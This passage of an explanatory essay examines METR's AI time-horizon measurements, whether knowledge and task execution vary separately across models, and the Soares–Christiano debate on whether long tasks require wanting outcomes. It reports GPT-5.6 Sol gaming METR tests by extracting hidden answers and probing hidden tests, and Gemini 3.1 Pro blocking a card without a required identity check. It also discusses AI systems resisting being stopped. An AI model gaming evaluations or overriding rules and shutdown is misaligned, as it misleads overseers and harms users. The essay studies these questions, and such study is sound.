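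4. Fit a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic curve, with the formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in minutes, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more able model has a higher α, and β determines how sharply the chance of success falls each time the length doubles. When p is 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is the length at which log₂ t = α/β.

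Suppose an invented model makes ten attempts at each of five tasks:

| Time a skilled person needs | Successes out of 10 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 9 | 9 to 1 |
| 45 minutes | 8 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 hours | 5 | Even |
| 12 hours | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 27 hours | 1 | 1 to 9 |

These results lie exactly on a curve with α = 5.19 and β = 0.69. On this curve, the odds of success are 180 divided by the task's length in minutes, so the 50% horizon is 180 minutes, or three hours.

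An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 180 / 4 = 45 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is 20 minutes, and the 99% horizon is under two minutes. The horizon drops this much because success depends only weakly on task length. Halving a task's length only doubles the odds, so getting from even odds to 4 to 1 means halving it twice. If β were twice as large, the 80% horizon would be 90 minutes.

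METR found that real models' 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons, rather than the third that Ord's constant failure rate predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

A three-hour horizon means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a person three hours, though the model itself may finish in ten minutes. It doesn't mean that the model can do whatever a person can do in three hours. The invented model fails the other half of the three-hour tasks and one in ten of the 20-minute ones.

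### The record from 2025 to late 2026

In March 2025 the best model METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the task suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 of the models again, including these five:

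| Model | Old suite | New suite | 95% interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5 min | 4 min | 2 to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

GPT-5's measured horizon was 55% longer on the new task suite than on the old one, mainly because the tasks were different. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131 with the new suite.

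The new suite soon became too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find where success drops to half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and few were left. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

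METR (2026) encountered another difficulty in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected these attempts and whether METR counted them as successes.

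The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues uses new, harder tasks that still have checkable answers. On these, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Some of this fourfold gap may come from the change of tasks, which also affected the estimates in January, but the January revision changed the estimates for recent models by much less.

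### Work that no program can score

A program can't easily check some kinds of work, such as deciding which experiment to run next or whether an argument is good. METR's update therefore includes tasks that depend on judgment.

In one of them, models design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but according to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results can both be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to want to use.

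In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. Judging one argument requires little execution, so a long chain of steps can't explain a poor score. The model has to recognise a bad argument without any outside feedback to reveal a mistake.

On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people in the study. One likely reason for the difference is that, during reinforcement learning, a program can score code or a mathematical answer thousands of times a day, while the value of a research direction may take months to become clear.

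Models are also getting better at work that requires judgment, but the rate of improvement is hard to measure. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects this to remain difficult. The 27-hour horizon therefore applies only to tasks with checkable answers, and we can't assume that models can handle 27 hours of choosing what to research.

### How accurate the horizons are

The measure depends on how long people take to do each task, and these times are least reliable for the long tasks that now matter most. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and used estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the task lengths across the whole suite are expert estimates. Better data would be expensive, because timing two people on each of 50 tasks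 that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. If two people each finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after ten, METR records the length as four hours, which makes the task look easier than it is. Failures were common in the original study, where people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

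ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to see how much these problems matter:

- Taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%.
- Including the uncertainty in human times makes the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
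- The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is more robust because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, a measured rise from one hour to eight hours was actually a rise from 26 minutes to about three and a half hours, and both are three doublings.

An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel out. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check. More skilled people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would actually be growing faster than the chart shows.

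People with similar skills can also take very different amounts of time on the same task, depending on how well they know the project. When METR timed people on real changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's horizons are much closer to the contractors' times than the maintainers'. A model with a four-hour horizon might therefore save a company only half an hour on a task if the alternative is an employee who wrote the original code.

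Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

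This mainly affects older models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But they point out that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for tasks longer than those in the suite. The time humans need for a task predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but much less well in some other areas, including video understanding. A time horizon in one field is therefore weak evidence about another.

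### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The most practically important criticism is that real work is harder than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts of task length with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he finds that the forecasts are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models as of September, the forecast is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

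The forecasts in this comparison are extrapolations from an index that combines many benchmarks, not METR's measurements. METR's highest figure is 27 hours at 50% success. 80% horizons have usually been around a fifth as long, so the corresponding 80% horizon would be five or six hours. A forecast of 26.7 hours at 80% is therefore probably several times too high, and the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, though still very large.

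In November, OpenAI published data on how often its agents complete the research tasks that its staff give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates without human help for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of this table are a rough calculation, which puts METR's type of curve through the two rates and treats each range as a single length in its middle:

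| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison, but it is very uncertain because estimating it means extending the curve far below two hours, the shortest task length in the data. The 50% horizon needs much less extrapolation and is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is therefore large at either success rate, but considerably smaller at 50%.

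The choice of success rate also affects how fast progress looks. The implied 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones.

Part of this may be due to impossible tasks rather than to the agents. METR checked that a person could complete every task in its original suite, but researchers may ask for things that nobody could do, such as getting an idea to work when the idea turns out to be wrong. Naam discusses this possibility as one objection to his argument. If 15% of the tasks given to the invented model with the three-hour horizon were impossible, it would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would cut its 80%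 horizon from 45 minutes to about 11. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

The tasks in OpenAI's data also changed between March and October. The Rundown AI notes that success rates could have risen because the company's agents improved or because its staff learned which tasks to give them.

Even so, several other results support Naam's main point. OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. Fortune (2026) reported from OpenAI's September data that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

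Google's safety report for its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the process from end to end. This is compatible with AI finishing long, self-contained tasks alone, since a project can't move faster than the parts that still need people.

METR had noticed part of the problem in its first study. It rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was new or the environment changed. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, so METR found no sign that progress on messy work had stalled. OpenAI's figures suggest the same at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%.

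### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon measures the ability to finish well-specified tasks, which combines knowledge, planning and execution. METR says its tasks of under a minute test knowledge and don't require agency. Longer tasks require all three, and a failed run doesn't show which one was missing. The horizon alone also doesn't show why it has grown, but METR attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, together with better reasoning and use of tools.

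The scaffold also affects the result. When METR moved its tests to different software, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on the same tasks, and o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes.

A model's propensity to pursue goals also affects its time horizon, because a model that gives up early will finish fewer long tasks. But we can't tell from the horizon how large this effect is. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows a different problem. A model that finds a hidden answer may be pursuing a high score very effectively, and its horizon can be longer or shorter depending on how METR counts that run.

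METR also supplies the goal in every task, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't measure whether a model would pursue a goal nobody had given it or keep working after its user told it to stop.

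## Whether knowledge and task execution vary separately across models

A time horizon can't show whether knowledge and execution improve together, so researchers give many models many tests and check whether the models that know the most are also the best at carrying out tasks.

### What a separate axis would look like

Suppose four invented models take two quizzes and attempt two kinds of task, with these percentage scores:

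| Model | Chemistry quiz | History quiz | Database moves | Trip bookings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 26 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| B | 38 | 32 | 48 | 42 | 40 |
| C | 52 | 58 | 62 | 68 | 60 |
| D | 86 | 84 | 76 | 74 | 80 |

All four tests put the models in the same order. A rank correlation compares only the order, and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), so here it is 1 for every pair of tests. Anyone who stopped there would conclude that the tests measure a single ability. But the table looks different after subtracting each model's average from its scores:

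| Model | Chemistry quiz | History quiz | Database moves | Trip bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +6 | −6 | −4 |
| B | −2 | −8 | +8 | +2 |
| C | −8 | −2 | +2 | +8 |
| D | +6 | +4 | −4 | −6 |

A and D are better at quizzes than their averages suggest, while B and C are better at tasks. Each row has to add up to zero, so some pluses and minuses are inevitable, but the two quizzes always share a sign, and so do the two tasks, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise. Knowledge and execution are statistically distinct axes if quizzes and tasks still rank systems differently, in a consistent way, after removing general ability.

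Principal component analysis does this more systematically. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In this table, the first component weights all four tests equally and accounts for 94% of the variance. The second weights the quizzes positively and the tasks negatively, and accounts for 5%. Researchers check whether such a small component is more than noise by running the same calculation on random tables of the same shape, a method called parallel analysis. The second component here would fail that check, because four models are far too few.

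Item response models, which come from educational testing, instead describe how ability turns into a score. With one ability, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI fits a curve like this to each benchmark for its Capabilities Index, which puts all models on a single scale.

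With two abilities, a(θ − b) becomes a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b, where θ₁ could be knowledge and θ₂ execution. For example, a quiz might have a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and b = 0, and a database task a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 1 and b = 0.5. A model with a knowledge of 1 and an execution of 0 then scores 73% on the quiz and 50% on the task. A model with a knowledge of 0 and an execution of 1 scores 50% on the quiz and 62% on the task. The two models rank differently on the two tests, whereas a formula with a single ability would rank them the same way on both unless one of the scores were a fluke.

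### The case for a single ability

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. It sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another almost as well when the two are from different categories. These categories don't separate knowledge from execution, though.

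In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance in scores across 39 benchmarks. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a more dominant factor, which explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

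These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. Ten benchmarks that measure much the same thing will produce one large factor, and a table with few agentic tests (tests where a model has to carry out a task) can't reveal much about execution. Component analysis also needs a complete table, so Epoch AI filled in missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models. These estimates repeat patterns already in the data, which may make those patterns look stronger than they are.

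### Claudiness

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis gives its largest weights to these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
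| VPCT | Understanding images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very advanced mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores highly on this component if, relative to its general capability, it is good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

This component suggests that agentic ability can vary separately from vision and advanced maths. It doesn't show whether agentic ability varies separately from knowledge, because none of the seven benchmarks mainly tests what a model knows. The component was also only borderline significant in the parallel analysis.

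Epoch AI considers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tests that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers improve them all.

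Examples from AI history fit both the view that the link between different abilities is contingent and the view that it is deep. AlphaGo fits the first view, because it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models fit the second, because learning to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI treats the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. A better test would be a benchmark of a task so unusual that no developer had trained for it. If scores still followed general ability, that would be evidence for the deep world, but outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

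### Why two abilities can rise together

Cars have become both safer and more fuel-efficient since the 1970s, so safety and fuel economy correlate strongly across cars from that period. Both improved because manufacturers had decades to work on them and customers wanted both, not because safety features such as airbags save petrol.

The same can happen with models. Suppose a model's knowledge score is G + k and its execution score is G + t. G stands for everything that raises both, such as a later release date or a larger training budget, while k and t are specific to each score and unrelated to each other. If k and t vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is:

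correlation = variance of G / (variance of G + variance of k)

If k and t have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation depends entirely on how different the models are in G:

| Models compared | Standard deviation of G | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Released over many years | 15 points | 0.9 |
| Released over one year | 5 points | 0.5 |
| Released in the same few months | 2.5 points | 0.2 |

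Knowledge and execution have the same relationship in all three rows, so a high correlation across models doesn't show that they are one ability, nor does a low correlation among very similar models show that they are unconnected.

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when the models tested span a wide range of release dates. Its METR results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

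Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size, measured by number of weights, from the correlations between scores on 19 sets of difficult reasoning and language questions. The average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size explained, so size accounts for some of the agreement, but much of it remains.

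Kearns also found that a standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, while his own model gave two large ones with 41% and 36%. His model adjusted for size and also stretched the scores near 0% and 100%. The stretching alone split the factor in almost the same way, so the number of abilities an analysis finds can depend on how the scores are scaled.

A more direct approach is to compare the execution of models with equal knowledge. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, but whose scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by 30 points. The low overall correlation reported in the paper is less informative, because the models' MMLU scores were so similar that a high correlation was very unlikely.

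The MMLU scores came from models straight after pretraining, but the SWE-bench scores came from their finished versions. Some of the 30-point difference may therefore come from later training. That would still be evidence against a single ability explaining both scores, because it would mean that later training can make models that started with equal knowledge differ in task execution.

MMLU covers only some kinds of knowledge. Qin and colleagues turned records of successful agent runs into questions that a model can answer without acting. For instance, they showed a model the first steps of a software repair and asked it to pick the best next step or write the next command. Scores on these questions tracked agentic performance much better than scores on ordinary tests did. Good agents may therefore differ from bad ones partly in their knowledge of what to do next.

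### Four axes, with people on the same scales

A statistical model from August 2026 extends Epoch AI's index from one ability to four and adds human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. A single ranking can't reproduce both the human and AI results, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

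The four axes are Fluid Intelligence, Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, Agentic Capabilities, and Legacy QA, which consists mostly of older question-answering tests. The scientific axis comes mainly from questions about chemistry, biology and physics, plus FrontierMath. The agentic axis comes from long tasks such as freelance work and software repair.

By August 2026, the best AI models had probably passed each human group on the scientific axis, with a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 depending on the group, but they were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist on the agentic axis. The difference is partly because the science tests cover whole fields, which favours systems trained on a wide range of text. Even people with doctorates in the field scored 43% on one of the chemistry tests.

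A larger gap between AI and people on science than on tasks doesn't show that knowledge and task execution vary separately across AI models. Every model could be far ahead of people on science and roughly level with them on tasks, even if knowledge and execution always rose together from one model to the next.

The four-axis model also needs a lot of help to find its axes:

- **Sparse data.** Only 6% of the cells in the table contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six.
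- **Strong assumptions.** Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis gave two different sets of axes. They agreed only after the makers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and assumed that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before.
- **Unstable human scores.** Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, mostly much lower on the agentic axis. On those runs, AI models were close to passing every human group at agentic tasks too. The human scores on this axis rest on only a handful of measurements.

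The final version predicted left-out scores far better than a single scale did. But much of the improvement could come from separating out abstract puzzles or older tests, rather than from separating science from agentic tasks. A version with three axes might have helped settle this, but its runs gave inconsistent results.

Its formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. In the invented database task above, an encyclopaedia with a knowledge of 6 and an execution of −2 would succeed 62% of the time. The makers tried a version in which passing a test requires all the abilities it draws on at once, which seems more realistic for long tasks, but the calculation didn't converge.

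### Predicting agents from ordinary tests

Early results suggested that ordinary tests predict agentic scores well, which one might not expect if knowledge and execution were separate. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models on eight ordinary tests. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%.

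Ruan and colleagues then used the component scores to predict results on two collections of agentic tasks. They fitted the prediction to weaker models and tested it on the strongest ones, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The predictions were accurate and relied heavily on scores from a programming test. They concluded that agentic ability follows from a model's other abilities, which was reasonable at the time. But many developers have since begun to train models specifically on agentic tasks, so execution can vary more independently of those abilities.

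Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, studied 14 newer models using four agentic benchmarks and 19 ordinary ones. For each agentic benchmark, they selected the 100 questions, out of nearly 60,000 in the ordinary benchmarks, that best predicted its scores. To predict each model's score, they chose the questions and fitted the prediction using only the other 13 models. The average error was 3.8 percentage points and the average rank correlation was 0.81. This accuracy makes the method useful to developers, since it costs less than a hundredth of a full agentic evaluation.

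SWE-bench Verified contains only text, yet 63 of the 100 questions that best predicted scores on it involved visual puzzles or images of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that the visual questions distinguish between their models, most of which already handle ordinary coding questions well. A question can therefore predict how well a model executes tasks without requiring any of the same abilities.

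The method may also work partly by recognising which developer made a model. For 11 of the 14 models, the other 13 included a closely related model from the same developer. When the researchers left out Claude Opus 4.6, for example, they could still fit the prediction to Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. If a developer's models tend to share a pattern of answers and a level of agentic skill, the answers will predict the skill even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

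Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, avoided this by leaving out all of a developer's related models together. They gave each of 15 models seven scores from ordinary tests, including a knowledge score from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They also scored each model on seven execution skills in about 97 simulated conversations with bank customers. These skills included keeping track of the situation, choosing the next action, recovering from errors and knowing when to stop.

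The ordinary scores predicted the models' success at the banking tasks only weakly (rank correlation 0.42). Adding the execution scores raised the correlation to 0.78. This improvement is less impressive than it looks because the execution scores and success rates came from the same conversations, so a model that chooses the wrong action gets a low score on both.

How well the ordinary tests predicted execution itself is more informative. The table shows six of the models, with the overall execution score that their ordinary test results would suggest:

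| Model | Knowledge | Predicted execution | Actual execution | Recovery from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6 | 66.5 | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.5 | 62.7 | 70.7 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0 | 68.5 | 54.8 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 68.3 | 65.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6 | 62.3 | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.7 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 47.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 have almost the same knowledge score, but their execution scores differ by 16 points. GLM-5.2 has a lower knowledge score than Gemini but a much higher execution score. When Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two sets and repeated the analysis on each, the models that did better or worse than predicted were mostly the same (rank correlation 0.80), so these differences weren't specific to a few tasks.

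They also restarted three models from identical points in a conversation. When a customer reported a stolen card, Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently blocked it without the required identity check in all three attempts. It did the same when its instructions included a reminder to check the requirements before acting. This doesn't show whether Gemini was unable to apply the rule or was able to but didn't, the problem the block-building experiments tried to solve.

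The predictions are sensitive to a setting that limits how heavily the calculation can rely on any one score. Guo and colleagues chose its main value after trying several. When they used an automatic procedure to choose it, predictions of overall execution from the ordinary tests were less accurate than guessing the average. The study also covers only banking. These limitations don't affect the direct comparison between models with similar knowledge.

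The two studies are compatible. Song and colleagues searched thousands of questions for any that predicted agentic scores, while Guo and colleagues chose seven abilities in advance and asked how much those abilities explained. Ordinary test results evidently contain a lot of information about which models will be good agents, but much less of that information comes from knowledge or reasoning than the success of PACE might suggest.

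### Changing the training

To find out what causes differences between models, researchers need to train two copies of a model differently and test both, because comparing finished models can't show the cause. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports such an experiment with a small Tencent model of about two billion weights. One copy had an extra stage of training on records of agents at work, including planning, writing code, searching the web and correcting mistakes. Both copies then had the same final training.

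| Agentic test | Without the extra stage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| GAIA (answering questions with web search) | 31.1 | 33.9 |
| EnConda-Bench (setting up software) | 19.8 | 21.5 |
| xbench (web research) | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| BFCL (calling the right function) | 59.3 | 58.0 |

Five of the six scores rose, with the largest gain in software repair. Only the score on BFCL, which mostly tests whether a model can write a correct tool call, fell. This fits the idea that the extra stage helped the model combine steps more than it helped with individual steps. But all six tests are agentic, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model's knowledge stayed the same.

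A comparison with Qwen3 4B, which has about twice as many weights, covers both:

| Test | Tencent's model | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 61.6 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 48.0 | 55.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 17.7 | 5.7 |
| GAIA | 33.9 | 25.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 15.0 | 10.9 |

The smaller model scores lower than Qwen3 4B on knowledge tests but higher on agentic tests. If a single ability determined both results, one model should score higher on both kinds of test. The extra stage explains only part of the smaller model's agentic advantage, because the copy without it also beat Qwen3 4B on all three agentic tests in this table. The two models differ in many other ways, including their data and final training, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about causes than comparing the copies.

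It is also unclear how general the improvement is. The extra training data included software repairs, where the model improved most, so it may have learned habits specific to that kind of job rather than a general ability to carry out plans. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of the model on facts alone and another on tasks alone, then give both the same knowledge tests and a set of tasks unlike any in their training.

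On this evidence, knowledge and execution are partly separable. Models released years apart differ so much in both that either one predicts the other well, but among models from the same period, a knowledge score predicts execution poorly. Developers can also improve execution with training aimed at it. All 15 models in the banking study scored at least 84% on the knowledge test, so the results can't show how little a system could know and still carry out the work.

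## Whether finishing long tasks requires wanting outcomes

Even if the ability to carry out long tasks is partly separable from knowledge, it may not be separable from wanting, in the behaviourist sense of reliably causing an outcome despite obstacles. If ability and wanting are inseparable, a developer who builds an AI system to run month-long projects will also be building one that pursues outcomes, intentionally or not.

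### Soares's argument

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he argues that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact:

1. A long task takes place in a large world that keeps producing surprises. During a database move, a connection drops, a disk fills up, and some dates turn out to be words.
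2. A system that sets off in a new direction after each surprise won't reliably finish. It has to get past the obstacle and then return to the same target.
3. Returning to one target whatever gets in the way is wanting in the behaviourist sense, so a system that reliably finishes long tasks wants something.
4. That something need not be what its developers trained it to achieve or what its user asked for.

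The first three steps lead to the claim that finishing long tasks requires wanting outcomes. The fourth is a separate claim about what the system wants, and a reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

Soares supports both claims with human evolution. When hunters kill off a prey animal, people find something else to eat, and he thinks it is no accident that creatures who can do this have lasting desires. But evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they ended up wanting good food, warmth and the admiration of friends. These desires usually led to descendants at the time. People later invented birth control, which showed that leaving descendants had never been their goal.

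However, evolution is a single example, and Soares says he gives even less argument for his claim about the target. He also says the link between long tasks and wanting seems almost tautological to him, which is fair, since his definition of wanting is close to "finishes reliably despite obstacles."

However, which obstacles a system would overcome is an empirical question. One person who replied to Soares pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long plans but does nothing if its opponent flips the board over. Similarly, a system that moves databases might deal with bad dates and full disks but do nothing to prevent the manager from switching it off. Soares expects that a system which has to overcome new kinds of obstacles will become good at overcoming obstacles in general, including people who try to stop it. This prediction about how a skill generalises could be wrong even if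 long tasks do require wanting outcomes.

### Whether the model or the whole system wants the outcome

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, replied that Soares overstated the connection. Suppose moving a database takes 300 actions, and before each one a scaffold prompts a model for the action that would best help transfer the records intact. The model answers well, the scaffold runs the commands, and the records arrive.

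Christiano doubts that the model must want the records to arrive. To find out, one could ask it which action would best achieve a different goal, such as keeping the old database in use. If it answers equally well, it is good at predicting the results of actions, and there is no sign that it favours the move.

Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can avoid the problem by asking an AI for a complete plan and then switching it off. The plan would have to cover every possible surprise. For a project with 12 experiments in a row, each with 10 possible results, it would need a trillion branches, so somebody has to keep consulting the AI as the results come in. This isn't an objection to Christiano's arrangement, because there the model is consulted before every action.

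Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, answered that the model and scaffold together do want the records moved, because the combination keeps returning to that target. He treats wanting as a matter of degree, which prompts and scaffolds can increase. Another participant added that the combination could become dangerous even if nobody trains a network to have goals about the outside world. As tasks get harder, it becomes more efficient to let the system handle more obstacles itself.

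Christiano and Kokotajlo would expect the same behaviour from such a system. They differ on which kind of wanting deserves the name:

- **Christiano** holds that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. If the target is in the prompt, the user can change it by typing. He objects to defining wanting so broadly that a prompted model qualifies and then assuming that anything with wants will undermine its safety tests.
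- **Kokotajlo** agrees that a system would be very safe if people could see its wants and set them. He still counts these as wants, and he thinks that whether people will be able to see and control them in future systems is a further question.

Soares's claim is most convincing when applied to whole systems. Something has to keep directing the work back to the target, but this can be a scaffold or a manager that prompts the model with the same question 300 times, so the model need not have a target of its own.

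One participant who took Christiano's side thought it plausible that the model had no goals, provided that the agent got its ability to pursue long-term results from imitating people and from a scaffold that engineers had designed. The participant thought this would be much less plausible if most of that ability came from reinforcement learning. In 2023, most language-model agents were chat models with a prompt and a scaffold. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models directly on tasks with many steps, so the participant's condition no longer clearly holds.

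The participants also struggled to agree on a test. One gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred to a random novel from an American bookshop at least half the time. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, a model as "basically tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Others replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about what "tool-like" meant, and nobody had a definition that both sides accepted.

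### Byrnes's three ways out

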